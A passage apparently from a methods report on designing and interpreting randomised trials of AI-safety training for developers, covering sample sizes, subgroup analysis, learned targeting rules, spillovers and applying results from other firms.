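The main test should take place about six months after the course, use a new review pack, and include everyone who took part in the draw. The bank has to choose the trial's size based on the effect it expects at six months. If the general course's 8-point effect has shrunk to 4 points by then, the trial needs four times as many people.

All the arms should take the test in the same week, because AI tools keep changing. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who run trials of AI tools. One expert describes a model that began to refuse more requests while the team was still planning its experiment. If the bank lets people use an AI assistant in the test and a new version comes out between two test dates, the scores could change for reasons unrelated to training.

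### How many people it takes

For two arms of equal size, the total number of people is

N = 4 × variance × 7.84 ÷ effect².

The variance measures how much the outcome differs from person to person. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the share who succeed times the share who fail. If the outcome is whether someone spots one planted hazard, and about half of untrained staff do, the variance is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

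The 4 comes from splitting N people into two equal arms. Each arm's average has a variance of 2 × variance ÷ N, and these variances add, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 4 × variance ÷ N. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the result.

The 7.84 is 2.8 squared, and 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84. By the usual 5% standard, a result is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would miss significance by chance. A true effect 0.84 standard errors larger raises the share of trials that reach significance, called the power, to 80%.

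Finally, the formula divides by the square of the effect, so an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

With a variance of 0.25, the formula simplifies to 7.84 ÷ effect². The general course raises the share of hazards people find by 8 percentage points on average, so a trial comparing it with no training needs 7.84 ÷ 0.08² = 1,225 people.

Testing whether the course helps novices more than experienced staff takes more. The gains are 12 points and 2 points, an interaction of 10. Each gain rests on only part of the sample, and the difference between them contains the chance error of both. To allow for this, the bank multiplies the bottom of the formula by the two groups' shares of the workforce:

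7.84 ÷ (0.10² × 0.6 × 0.4) = 3,267 people.

That is 2.7 times as many as for the average effect. Statisticians often quote larger multiples. Kelly and colleagues say about four, and Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives 16. The multiples differ because the interactions differ in size. Gelman's figure is for two groups of equal size and a treatment that adds 25 points in one group and 15 in the other. If it adds 30 and 10, the multiple falls to four, and if it adds 40 and 0, detecting the interaction takes no more people than detecting the average effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a journal article for psychologists, sorts interactions into 12 types for the same reason, and warns that they are often modest in size. The bank's invented course is six times as effective for novices as for experienced staff. Real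 differences are likely to be smaller, so a real employer should expect to need a larger multiple.

A second version of the course is justified only if each subgroup does better with a different version (a crossover), so a clear interaction is not enough. The most direct way to test targeting is to compare matched training with the general course for everyone. With a gain of 2.8 percentage points, this trial needs 7.84 ÷ 0.028² = 10,000 people. If the sorting test puts a fifth of each group in the wrong course, the gain drops to 1.28 points and the trial needs almost 48,000 people.

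These numbers use the usual 5% significance threshold. Kelly and colleagues ask for 0.5% when a trial makes a new claim about the effects of AI, because an early false result can mislead a young field. That would raise the 1,225 to about 2,080. A supplier who wants to sell a course to the whole industry should accept the stricter threshold, but a bank choosing a course for its own staff can reasonably use 5%.

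Actual trials are much smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With one yes-or-no outcome per person, a trial of 110 people can reliably detect only effects of about 27 percentage points or more.

### Getting by with fewer people

The bank can reduce the trial's size most by testing only experienced staff, because they are the only people whose training changes under targeting. They gain 9 points from the advanced course and 2 from the general one, a difference of 7 points, so a trial comparing the two courses among them needs 7.84 ÷ 0.07² = 1,600 people. Across the whole workforce, the average difference is only 2.8 points because the other 60% take the general course either way.

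The saving depends on the bank already knowing that the general course is better for novices. Otherwise, it must also compare the courses among novices, where they differ by 8 points, and that takes another 1,225 people. Each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference, so the chance that both detect one is 64%.

Another way is to measure each person better. One yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of skill, and a test with several hazards is much less so. If each person does *m* tasks, and *r* is the correlation between one person's results on any two of them, then

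variance of the average = variance of one task × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *m*.

With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the variance falls to (1 + 9 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 28% of its value with one task, so the sample needed falls from 1,225 people to 343.

| Question | Difference to detect | People needed, one task each | People needed, ten tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the general course beat no training? | 8 points | 1,225 | 343 |
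| Does the general course help novices more? | 10 points | 3,267 | 915 |
| Does matched training beat the general course for the whole staff? | 2.8 points | 10,000 | 2,800 |
| Does the advanced course beat the general one for experienced staff? | 7 points | 1,600 | 448 |

Each added task reduces the required sample by less. Using twenty tasks would cut it from 343 people to 294, and no number of tasks could cut it below 245, because the remaining variance comes from real differences in skill between people. A test before the course can remove some of that variance too. If scores before and after the course correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the earlier score leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the variance, which cuts the sample from 343 to about 220. The earlier test has to be a full pack, because scores on two or three hazards are too erratic to predict much.

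Drawing lots for teams has the opposite effect. People on the same team have the same manager and similar work, so eight of them tell the bank less than eight strangers would. The number of people rises by a factor of

1 + (team size − 1) × correlation between teammates.

For teams of eight with a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' results, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.35, from 1,225 people to about 1,654, or 207 teams. For departments of 50 with the same correlation, the factor is 3.45, and the trial would need more than 4,200 people. Giving each person more tasks doesn't average out what teammates have in common. With ten tasks each, the required sample rises from 343 people to about 770 for teams of eight, if the correlation of 0.05 also holds between teammates' results on different tasks.

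### How subgroup findings go wrong

If a course has no effect on anyone and an analyst compares trained with untrained staff in 20 separate subgroups, the chance that at least one comparison is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. People can run such searches honestly, since a training department whose course had no average effect will want to know whether it helped someone. If the department tests enough subgroups, it will find one that appears to have benefited, such as mid-career staff in the payments team.

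Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a hypothetical researcher disappointed by a *p*-value of 0.14, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 14% of the time. The researcher splits the sample by the age of the participants' fathers, gets 0.048 and declares success. Gelman gives real examples, such as a claim that men's arm size affects their political attitudes, an effect that appeared only after the researchers took the parents' social status into account.

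The remedy is to register a few subgroups in advance and treat any other subgroup finding as something to test in the next trial. If the bank has good reasons for ten subgroups, it can require each comparison to be significant at the 0.5% level instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false positive across the ten at about 5%.

Another mistake is to conclude that the course works only in one subgroup because its effect is significant there but not in another. Suppose a trial of the general course includes 1,225 people, 735 novices and 490 experienced staff. Novices gain 9 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 16) and experienced staff gain 7 (about −2 to 16). Only the novices' gain is significant, but the two gains differ by only 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 either way, so the trial gives no reason to treat the groups differently.

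If the course added 8 points in both groups, a trial of that size would find a significant effect in exactly one of them about half the time. Kelly and colleagues therefore recommend testing the interaction itself, and Data Colada lists the mistake as one likely reason so many studies with too few participants seem to succeed.

Statistically significant results from small trials also overestimate the effect. Gelman gives the example of a trial with 80% power to detect the average effect but only 10% power to detect an interaction half as large. When the interaction is significant, the estimate averages more than three times the true value. The bank would have the same problem if it compared the two courses among 80 experienced developers with one task each. A difference would have to be at least 22 points to be significant, but the true difference is 7, so any significant result would be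 at least three times too large. A manager who relied on it would overpay for the advanced course.

Kelly and colleagues cite research in the social and behavioural sciences in which other researchers repeated published studies and typically found less than half the original effect. An employer who plans a trial around a supplier's published result should therefore allow for an effect half as large.

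### Letting the data choose the rule

So far the bank has chosen its dividing line in advance, but it could instead use the trial's results to find the line that works best. *Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017) describes how to do this. The bank lists the rules it would be willing to use, such as "everyone who scores above 60 takes the advanced course" and the same rule for every other possible score. For each rule, it looks at the people who were randomly assigned the course that the rule would have given them, and uses their results to estimate how the whole staff would have done under that rule. It then subtracts the cost of the training and picks the rule with the best result.

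The method doesn't test whether any subgroup's effect is significant. Kitagawa and Tetenov argue that confidence intervals and *p*-values don't tell a decision-maker which rule to follow. They applied the method to a trial of American job training with 11,204 adults, two-thirds of whom were randomly chosen to be eligible for training and help with finding work. The outcome was earnings over the next 30 months.

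| Who is eligible | Share of people | Gain per person | Gain after a cost of $774 per eligible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | $1,157 | $385 |
| Best rule with one threshold for education and one for past earnings | 93%, or 83% after costs | $1,277 | $687 |
| Best rule that adds education and past earnings into one score | 90% | $1,408 | $712 |

The learned rules look better, but their gains are measured on the same people whose results were used to choose the rules. Making everyone eligible is one of the candidate rules, so the chosen rule cannot look worse than making everyone eligible, even if the training helps everybody equally.

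The small size of the excluded group is another reason for doubt. Before costs, the rule with two thresholds beats eligibility for all by $120 per person, and the whole gain comes from leaving out 7% of people, fewer than 800. A gain that large would require eligibility to have lowered their earnings by an average of about $1,700. If their earnings vary as much as everyone else's, the margin of error on that figure is about $2,400. The method also picked these people because their results looked bad, which can exaggerate the estimated loss.

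The solution is to test the rule on people whose results were not used to choose it. The bank could use half of its trial to find the best dividing line and the other half to check it. In the second half, it needs to compare only people above the line who were randomly assigned to the advanced course with people above the line who were randomly assigned to the general one. If the advanced course is no better for them, the line was a product of chance.

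Simple rules are also safer than complicated ones. In Athey and Wager (2017), *Efficient Policy Learning*, the limit on how far a learned rule can fall short of the best rule on the list grows with the square root of

complexity of the rules ÷ number of people.

A set of rules four times as complex therefore needs four times as many people for the same guarantee. Kitagawa and Tetenov also tried a very flexible rule, which had an estimated gain of $1,867 per person but divided people by education and earnings so patchily that an agency would struggle to apply it. A single cutoff on one test is about as simple as a rule can be, and staff can understand it.

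Athey and Wager's method uses the data more efficiently than a plain split. It divides people into several parts, predicts each person's response with a model fitted only to the other parts, and corrects the prediction using that person's actual outcome. It still uses everyone's data to choose the final rule, so the bank needs new people to measure how much the rule gains.

According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of such methods, Athey and Wager's main advance was to extend them to data in which treatment was not randomly assigned. A bank could learn a targeting rule from the records of an old voluntary course only if the records contained whatever influenced both who enrolled and how well they did, or if something close to a lottery affected enrolment. The first condition fails because keenness affects both, and personnel files do not record it.

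The estimates behind a targeting rule also stop holding if people can change their answers to get what they want. Kitagawa and Tetenov chose education and past earnings partly because officials can check them. Developers at the bank could deliberately score low on its test if they learn that a low score gets them an extra day away from their desks.

### What a company of 200 can do

A company with 200 developers, 80 of them experienced, is too small for most of these trials. If it trains half of them and gives each person ten tasks, it has a 57% chance of detecting the general course's 8-point effect. Adding a full pack of tasks before the course raises that chance to about 76%, close to the usual target of 80%. The company should randomize individuals if it can, because randomizing 25 teams of eight would lower the chance from 57% to about 30%.

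The trial doesn't require leaving 100 people untrained for good, which would be hard to defend. A trainer can teach only so many people at once, so the company will probably train in waves anyway and only needs to randomise the order. It could train 100 people in January, test all 200 in early July and train the others afterwards. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed regards such phased introductions as a cheap opportunity that companies rarely use. California ran a large trial of this kind. In a welfare-to-work programme that Athey and Wager reanalysed, with 19,170 people from four counties, some registrants got access at once and the others had to wait until 1993. The call-centre company that introduced its AI coaching tool in stages came close to this design, but it didn't randomise the order in which teams got the tool.

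No untrained group remains once the second wave is trained, so the company can measure effects only for as long as the gap between waves. Measuring an effect at six months, for example, requires waves at least six months apart. The company should also compare trained people only with untrained people measured on the same date.

It is harder to tell whether the advanced course is worth buying. This comparison needs no untrained group, so it can include all 80 experienced developers. In each wave, a random draw assigns half of them to the general course and half to the advanced one, and each developer takes the test six months after training. With ten tasks per developer, the chance of a significant result is only 22%, even if the advanced course is truly 7 points better. But the company can decide without a significant result. If the two courses cost the same, it can choose the one with the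 better average, which in this example would be the right one 88% of the time. If the advanced course costs much more, the company should want stronger evidence before paying, since a course that is no better would still have the higher average half of the time.

Other companies can supply that evidence. The comparison needs 448 experienced developers, so six companies of this size would be enough, or four if everyone also takes a full pack before training. The companies can also share the work of writing the tests. Paskov and colleagues' experts suggest that groups of organisations build common libraries of tasks, and companies can share a review pack about a fictional assistant without revealing anything about their own products.

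Each company should randomise its own staff and compare them with each other before anyone combines the results. In the California data, the share of people with immediate access to the programme ranged from 50% to 86% between counties, and the average quarterly income of those without it ranged from about $640 to $1,040. Pooling the four counties directly would have mixed the programme's effect with the differences between the counties. Companies that can't coordinate a joint trial can still report the average, the spread and the number of people for every course and subgroup, as Kelly and colleagues recommend, so that someone else can combine the results later.

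## Applying firm-level results to individuals and to other organisations

An employer that cannot run or join a trial has to rely on results from other trials. Those results may describe whole firms, when the employer wants to know what a course will do for its developers. They may also come from firms quite unlike its own. Either mismatch can lead the employer to choose the wrong course.

### Startups that studied how other firms use AI

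*Mapping AI into Production* (Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 515 startups in an online accelerator, a programme that coaches young companies and introduces them to investors. The median company had four people. According to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, every company received about $25,000 worth of credits and tools from AI suppliers, and three hours of technical training a week.

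The researchers varied the content of a weekly 60-minute workshop, in which 260 companies studied ordinary startup methods, such as defining a customer and testing an idea, and the other 255 studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI. One case was FazeShift, whose software handles money that customers owe to a business. Clerks usually do this in eight steps, moving data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift automated all eight steps, leaving only the exceptions to people.

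| Outcome | Companies that studied the cases, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses for AI found | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment that founders expected to need | 39.5% lower, or about $220,000 less |
| Demand for staff | No difference |

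These effects are large for an hour a week, and some are better supported than others. The founders reported their own uses for AI, and those who had spent weeks hearing about such uses had more reason to notice and list them. Two reviewers checked each entry and removed duplicates, but they couldn't add uses that control companies forgot to mention. The revenue results are less prone to this problem. However, the revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, which covers about 25 of the 255 companies. A typical company may therefore have gained much less than the average.

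The trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists three main outcomes: uses for AI, an index of progress, and survival after six months. Revenue and expected investment were secondary outcomes. According to Buteau's *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, the measurements in the table cover about ten weeks, so they can't show whether more of the companies survived.

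The cases worked about as well for founders without a technical background as for those with one, and the companies furthest ahead at the start did not gain more overall. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post by thinkingaides written with AI assistance, quotes one partial exception from the paper. The gain in paying customers was larger among companies that had none at the start, which is unsurprising, since the others had already reached that milestone. These results do not suggest that technical and non-technical founders need separate courses. But a trial of 515 companies could easily miss a moderate difference between subgroups, because interactions take large samples to detect.

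Both groups had the same tools and technical lessons, but one also received examples of where other firms had used AI and how they had rearranged their work, which added something that technical instruction had not. A safety course could use examples in the same way. Alongside a lesson on prompt injection, the bank could study a company that moved its safety check from the day before launch to the day a developer first asks for a risky permission. This is an inference from a trial about growth, and the trial's registration describes the treatment as encouragement as well as knowledge, so part of the effect may have come from urging founders on.

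The trial did not measure safety. It counted tasks, customers and money, but not errors or output quality, as thinkingaides points out. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes one startup that automated classification, compliance checking and bid pricing without hiring technical staff, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme. This counts as a success by the trial's measures even if the compliance checks were wrong. A company that finds 44% more uses for AI has that many more to review, so employers who run similar workshops should expect to need more safety training afterwards.

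### Why a firm's gain is not each person's gain

A four-person company's revenue can rise from $10,000 to $19,000 without anyone in it becoming 1.9 times as skilled. The founders may have dropped a weak product or found one large customer. Changes in a firm's safety outcomes are also hard to attribute to individual improvement, especially when colleagues learn from one another.

Imagine that the bank trains half of each team. Six months later, the trained developers find 8 percentage points more of the planted hazards than they would have found without the course. Their untrained teammates find 3 points more, because they sit in the same launch reviews and pick up some of what the others learned. An evaluator could then arrive at any of these figures:

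| Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|
| Trained developers, against the same people had there been no course | 8 points |
| Trained developers, against untrained teammates | 8 − 3 = 5 points |
| The whole bank, against a similar bank with no course | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 points |

A trial that randomises people within teams estimates a gain of only 5 points, because the comparison group has also improved. A trial that randomises between banks estimates 5.5 points, because it averages over people who never took the course. Dividing 5.5 by one half, the share of staff who were trained, gives 11 points, which overstates their gain because it includes what their colleagues gained.

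An evaluator who has both kinds of comparison can recover the missing figure:

gain of the trained = firm's gain + share untrained × gap within teams

= 5.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 8 points.

To estimate both, researchers randomly choose which firms or teams get any training, then randomly choose who within them attends. They should also vary the share trained, because the 3-point spillover comes from a bank that trained half its staff. If it had trained one developer in ten, the others might have learned almost nothing from their trained colleagues. If it trains everyone, people may reinforce one another and gain more than 8 points.

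Spillovers can also be harmful. If the untrained developers start leaving the checking to their trained teammates and get 2 points worse, the gap within teams widens to 10 points, but the bank as a whole gains only 3. An evaluator who compared developers only within teams would therefore report the largest effect for the course that helped the bank least.

Training at one firm can also affect others. If it makes one bank's AI assistant harder to attack, some attackers will switch to a bank with a weaker one. The industry as a whole therefore gains less than the trained bank does, which matters to a regulator deciding whether to require the course.

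### Trials that looked beyond the trainee

The clearest evidence on who benefits besides the trainees comes from Espinosa and Stanton's *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations* (2022), a study of a Colombian government agency that conducts investigations. The agency used a lottery to choose 63 of 526 frontline workers for 120 hours of training, mostly in legal analysis, writing and the specifics of their jobs. A separate unit set everyone's weekly goals and scored how far they met them.

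| | Average goal score, April–June 2018 | April–June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained frontline workers | 71.9% | 78.5% |
| Untrained frontline workers | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Managers | 70.8% | 73.0% |

The trained workers improved by 7.1 points more than their untrained colleagues, who hardly changed even though some trained workers had begun to help them. Comparing trained and untrained staff at this agency would therefore have given a figure close to the trainees' own gain, but it would have missed the gains among managers. Trained workers sent managers fewer emails asking for help, and the managers who had been in closest contact with the trainees improved most.

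Espinosa and Stanton cautiously attribute 1 of the managers' 2.2 points to the training. Managers outnumbered trainees two to one and earned more than twice as much as frontline workers, so even that one point accounts for about 45% of the programme's estimated benefit. The 45% depends on a model of how much managers' work is worth to the agency. The managers who worked closely with trainees were not chosen by lottery, so the evidence for this benefit is weaker than for the trainees' own gain.

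A bank could see something similar if trained developers stopped asking its security specialists routine questions. Overconfident developers would also ask fewer questions, but in Colombia the trainees' own scores rose, which suggests they had solved the problems and not just stopped mentioning them. Espinosa and Stanton also show in theory that a trainee's measured output can fall while the organisation benefits, if she spends more time helping others. For example, a developer whom colleagues start consulting about prompt injection might write fewer risk assessments of her own.

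Randomly assigning individuals limits what a study can find, as a trial of an AI assistant shows. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft's Copilot inside the email, document and meeting software they already used. People with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and those who used the tool in at least half of the weeks cut 3.6 hours from the usual 11.7. Time in meetings did not change.

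People can answer email faster on their own, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to cooperate. In Dillon and colleagues' trial of a tool, the typical participant had only one close colleague with access. Having more such colleagues made little difference, though, and the researchers suspect that larger changes take time and an institution-wide effort. A trial that gives a safety course to one developer per team would have the same limitation. It could show that she writes safer instructions for an assistant, but it could hardly show whether her team would move its launch review earlier if everyone had taken the course.

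The reverse mistake is to add up individual time savings and call the total a gain for the firm. An hour saved on email benefits the firm only if the worker uses it for something useful. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that traditional companies often made few changes to how they worked, even when individuals became more productive.

The trial most closely related to safety randomised whole factories. After the Rana Plaza building collapse killed more than 1,100 people in 2013, Bangladesh required garment factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. Boudreau (2023), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, worked with 29 foreign clothing buyers that enforced this rule on their suppliers. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers, and a random half of the factories faced enforcement first. Enforcement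 consisted of a little training for committee members and six months of intensive monitoring.

The committees met more often and did more risk assessments. Factories' scores on an index of visible safety conditions improved by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average factory from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%. The official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor. Boudreau had expected that stronger committees might lead workers to report more injuries, so treated the registers as the least reliable of the three measures.

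A factory's score combines what committee members learned, what managers repaired because a buyer was watching, and what other workers dared to report, so the 0.15 standard deviations can't be converted into the effect of training one committee member. An AI company can conclude that committees with outside backing may improve safety a little, but not that a short course does.

### The same course at a laboratory with fewer novices

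Suppose a result does describe individuals, and the only difficulty is that another organisation has different staff. The bank's invented general course added 12 points for novices and 2 for experienced developers, and the advanced one added 4 and 9. An AI laboratory is considering the same courses, but only 15% of its staff are novices, against 60% at the bank. It can keep the effect in each group and change the weights:

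| | Bank (60% novices) | Laboratory (15% novices) |
|---|---|---|
| General course for everyone | 8.0 points | 0.15 × 12 + 0.85 × 2 = 3.5 points |
| Advanced course for everyone | 6.0 points | 0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 9 = 8.25 points |
| Each group gets the course that suits it | 10.8 points | 0.15 × 12 + 0.85 × 9 = 9.45 points |

A laboratory that copied the bank's choice would get less than half the benefit it could get from the best single course. With these numbers, the general course is the better single choice if more than about 47% of staff are novices, and the advanced course is better if fewer are.

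Matching people to courses also helps the laboratory less than the bank, adding 1.2 points rather than 2.8, because most of the laboratory's staff suit the advanced course. If the sorting test puts a fifth of each group in the wrong course, the laboratory's average falls to about 8.0 points, and giving everyone the advanced course would work better. Offering two versions helps most when about half the staff suit each one.

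Reweighting assumes that novices and experienced developers at the laboratory respond to training like their counterparts at the bank. Using the same test and dividing line helps, but the group above the line at a laboratory may include professional red teamers who already find nearly everything the advanced course covers. If the other effects stay the same, the advanced course remains the better one as long as experienced staff gain more than about 3.4 points from it, which is comfortably below the 9 points assumed.

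Reweighting also can't account for differences that nobody measured. A novice surrounded by experts may already learn on the job what the general course teaches, so the course would add less than 12 points for her. The laboratory may also give developers more or less time for safety work than the bank does.

The reweighted figure is also less certain than the original. If 735 novices and 490 experienced developers take part in a trial of the general course against no training, with one yes-or-no task each, the margin of error on the average effect is about 5.6 points. Reweighting to match the laboratory's staff raises it to about 7.6 points, because the estimate then depends mostly on the 490 experienced developers. For the laboratory, the result is about as precise as one from a trial of 670 of its own staff. If the trial had included only 20 experienced developers, the reweighted result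 would be almost useless, however large the trial was overall.

### Firms that volunteer

Some differences between firms can't be explained by who works there. In the Copilot trial, how people had worked before explained about 12% of the variation in how often they used the tool, while their firm explained about 26%. People with access opened it in an average of 6.3% of weeks at the firm that used it least and 75% at the firm that used it most. Dillon and colleagues suggest training or management as possible reasons, but had no data on either. All 66 firms were large, had wanted early access to the tool and had agreed to take part in a study. Firms that did not volunteer probably vary even more.

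Random assignment within a volunteer firm gives a fair estimate for that firm, but volunteering can still distort the average. Take 100 AI companies, of which 20 are well run and would gain 8 points from a safety course, while the other 80 would gain 2. The true average is 3.2 points. If 15 of the well-run companies volunteer for a trial, but only five of the others do, the trial's average is

(15 × 8 + 5 × 2) ÷ 20 = 6.5 points,

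twice what the industry as a whole could expect. No flaw in the lottery caused this, and adding more staff from the same 20 companies would not reduce it. The bias can also go the other way. If the keenest companies already train their people well, another course adds little for them, and it would do more for the companies that stayed out.

The Bangladeshi trial shows this problem in practice. The buyers imposed the monitoring on their suppliers instead of asking for volunteers, so the trial included badly managed factories. Almost all of the improvement in compliance and safety came from factories with better management. The others did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. If only well-managed factories had volunteered, the programme would have looked more effective than it was. In the Chilean trial of letters and pamphlets, the gains also came mainly from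 firms that already had some safety practices.

The startups had applied to join the accelerator, and had few people and few established procedures to change. Buteau notes that founders of such a company can reorganise their work over a weekend. A bank's developers may need approval from security, legal and compliance departments to change a single form. The cases could still be useful there, but the bank should expect slower and smaller changes.

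An employer can ask for each firm's result, not just the average, and ask how the researchers recruited the firms. If a course added 6 points on average across 60 firms, and the true effects vary between firms with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average is quite precise, but the next firm could still see anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 16. A supplier who shows only its most successful client gives the employer very little information about what to expect.

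### Whether the firm keeps the gain

In the Bangladeshi factories, Boudreau measured the effects again nine to ten months after the first visit. The treated factories still complied better with the committee rule. Their safety scores were still higher than the control factories', but the difference was no longer statistically significant. With 84 factories, that could mean that the effect had faded or that the trial was too small to confirm it. Job satisfaction had dipped at first but later rose, though the rise was clear only in the better-managed factories. An evaluation with only one visit would have missed either the dip or the rise.

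Use of a new tool or method often peaks early. In the Copilot trial, 55% of people with access used it in the first weeks, and about 37% did in the last two months. The reduction in accidents in the Chilean trial, however, lasted at least 15 months. The startup trial was too short to show whether companies kept finding new uses for AI or had just made the obvious changes sooner than the others.

Early results can also be too pessimistic. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturers, found that firms adopting AI lost productivity and profit in the short run but gained later. Those firms were adopting technology, not training staff. But a team that rebuilds its launch review after training could easily launch more slowly for some months, and a manager who judged the change in that period might reverse it.

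A firm can lose a gain that every trainee keeps. If a fifth of the bank's developers leave each year and untrained people replace them, only 64% of those on the payroll two years later have taken the course, and an 8-point gain has shrunk to 5.1 points. The bank would have to train new arrivals just to stand still. Staff turnover was no problem in Colombia, where 14 of the 526 frontline workers had left by the end of 2022 and none of them was a trainee. (Chance alone would produce that pattern about one time in six, so it is weak evidence that training keeps people.)

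Staff turnover matters less if the course also leads the bank to change a default setting, but an evaluation that tests only the trainees would miss that benefit.

### A checklist for borrowed results

A result that fails the first test below provides no evidence on whether a course improves safety, though it may still suggest what to teach. If a result fails any of the other tests, there is reason to expect a different effect and to try the course on a small scale first.

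1. Did the trial measure what people did about safety, or something else, such as revenue, satisfaction or hours saved?
2. Did chance assign people, teams or whole firms? A gap between teammates leaves out what the untrained ones learned, and a difference between firms is not what one trainee gains.
3. How large a share of the staff took the course, and does the employer plan to train a similar share?
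4. What did the comparison group get? The startups' case studies came on top of weekly technical training, so they may do less for people who have had none.
5. Are there separate results for novices and experienced staff, with enough people in each? If so, the employer should reweight them to its own workforce and see whether the choice of course changes.
6. How did the firms come to take part, and how did the course do in the worst-run of them?
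7. Can the employer's own staff act on the lesson, given their deadlines, their software and the people who have to approve a change?
8. How long after the course did the researchers measure its effect, and how many of the employer's trainees will still work there by then?
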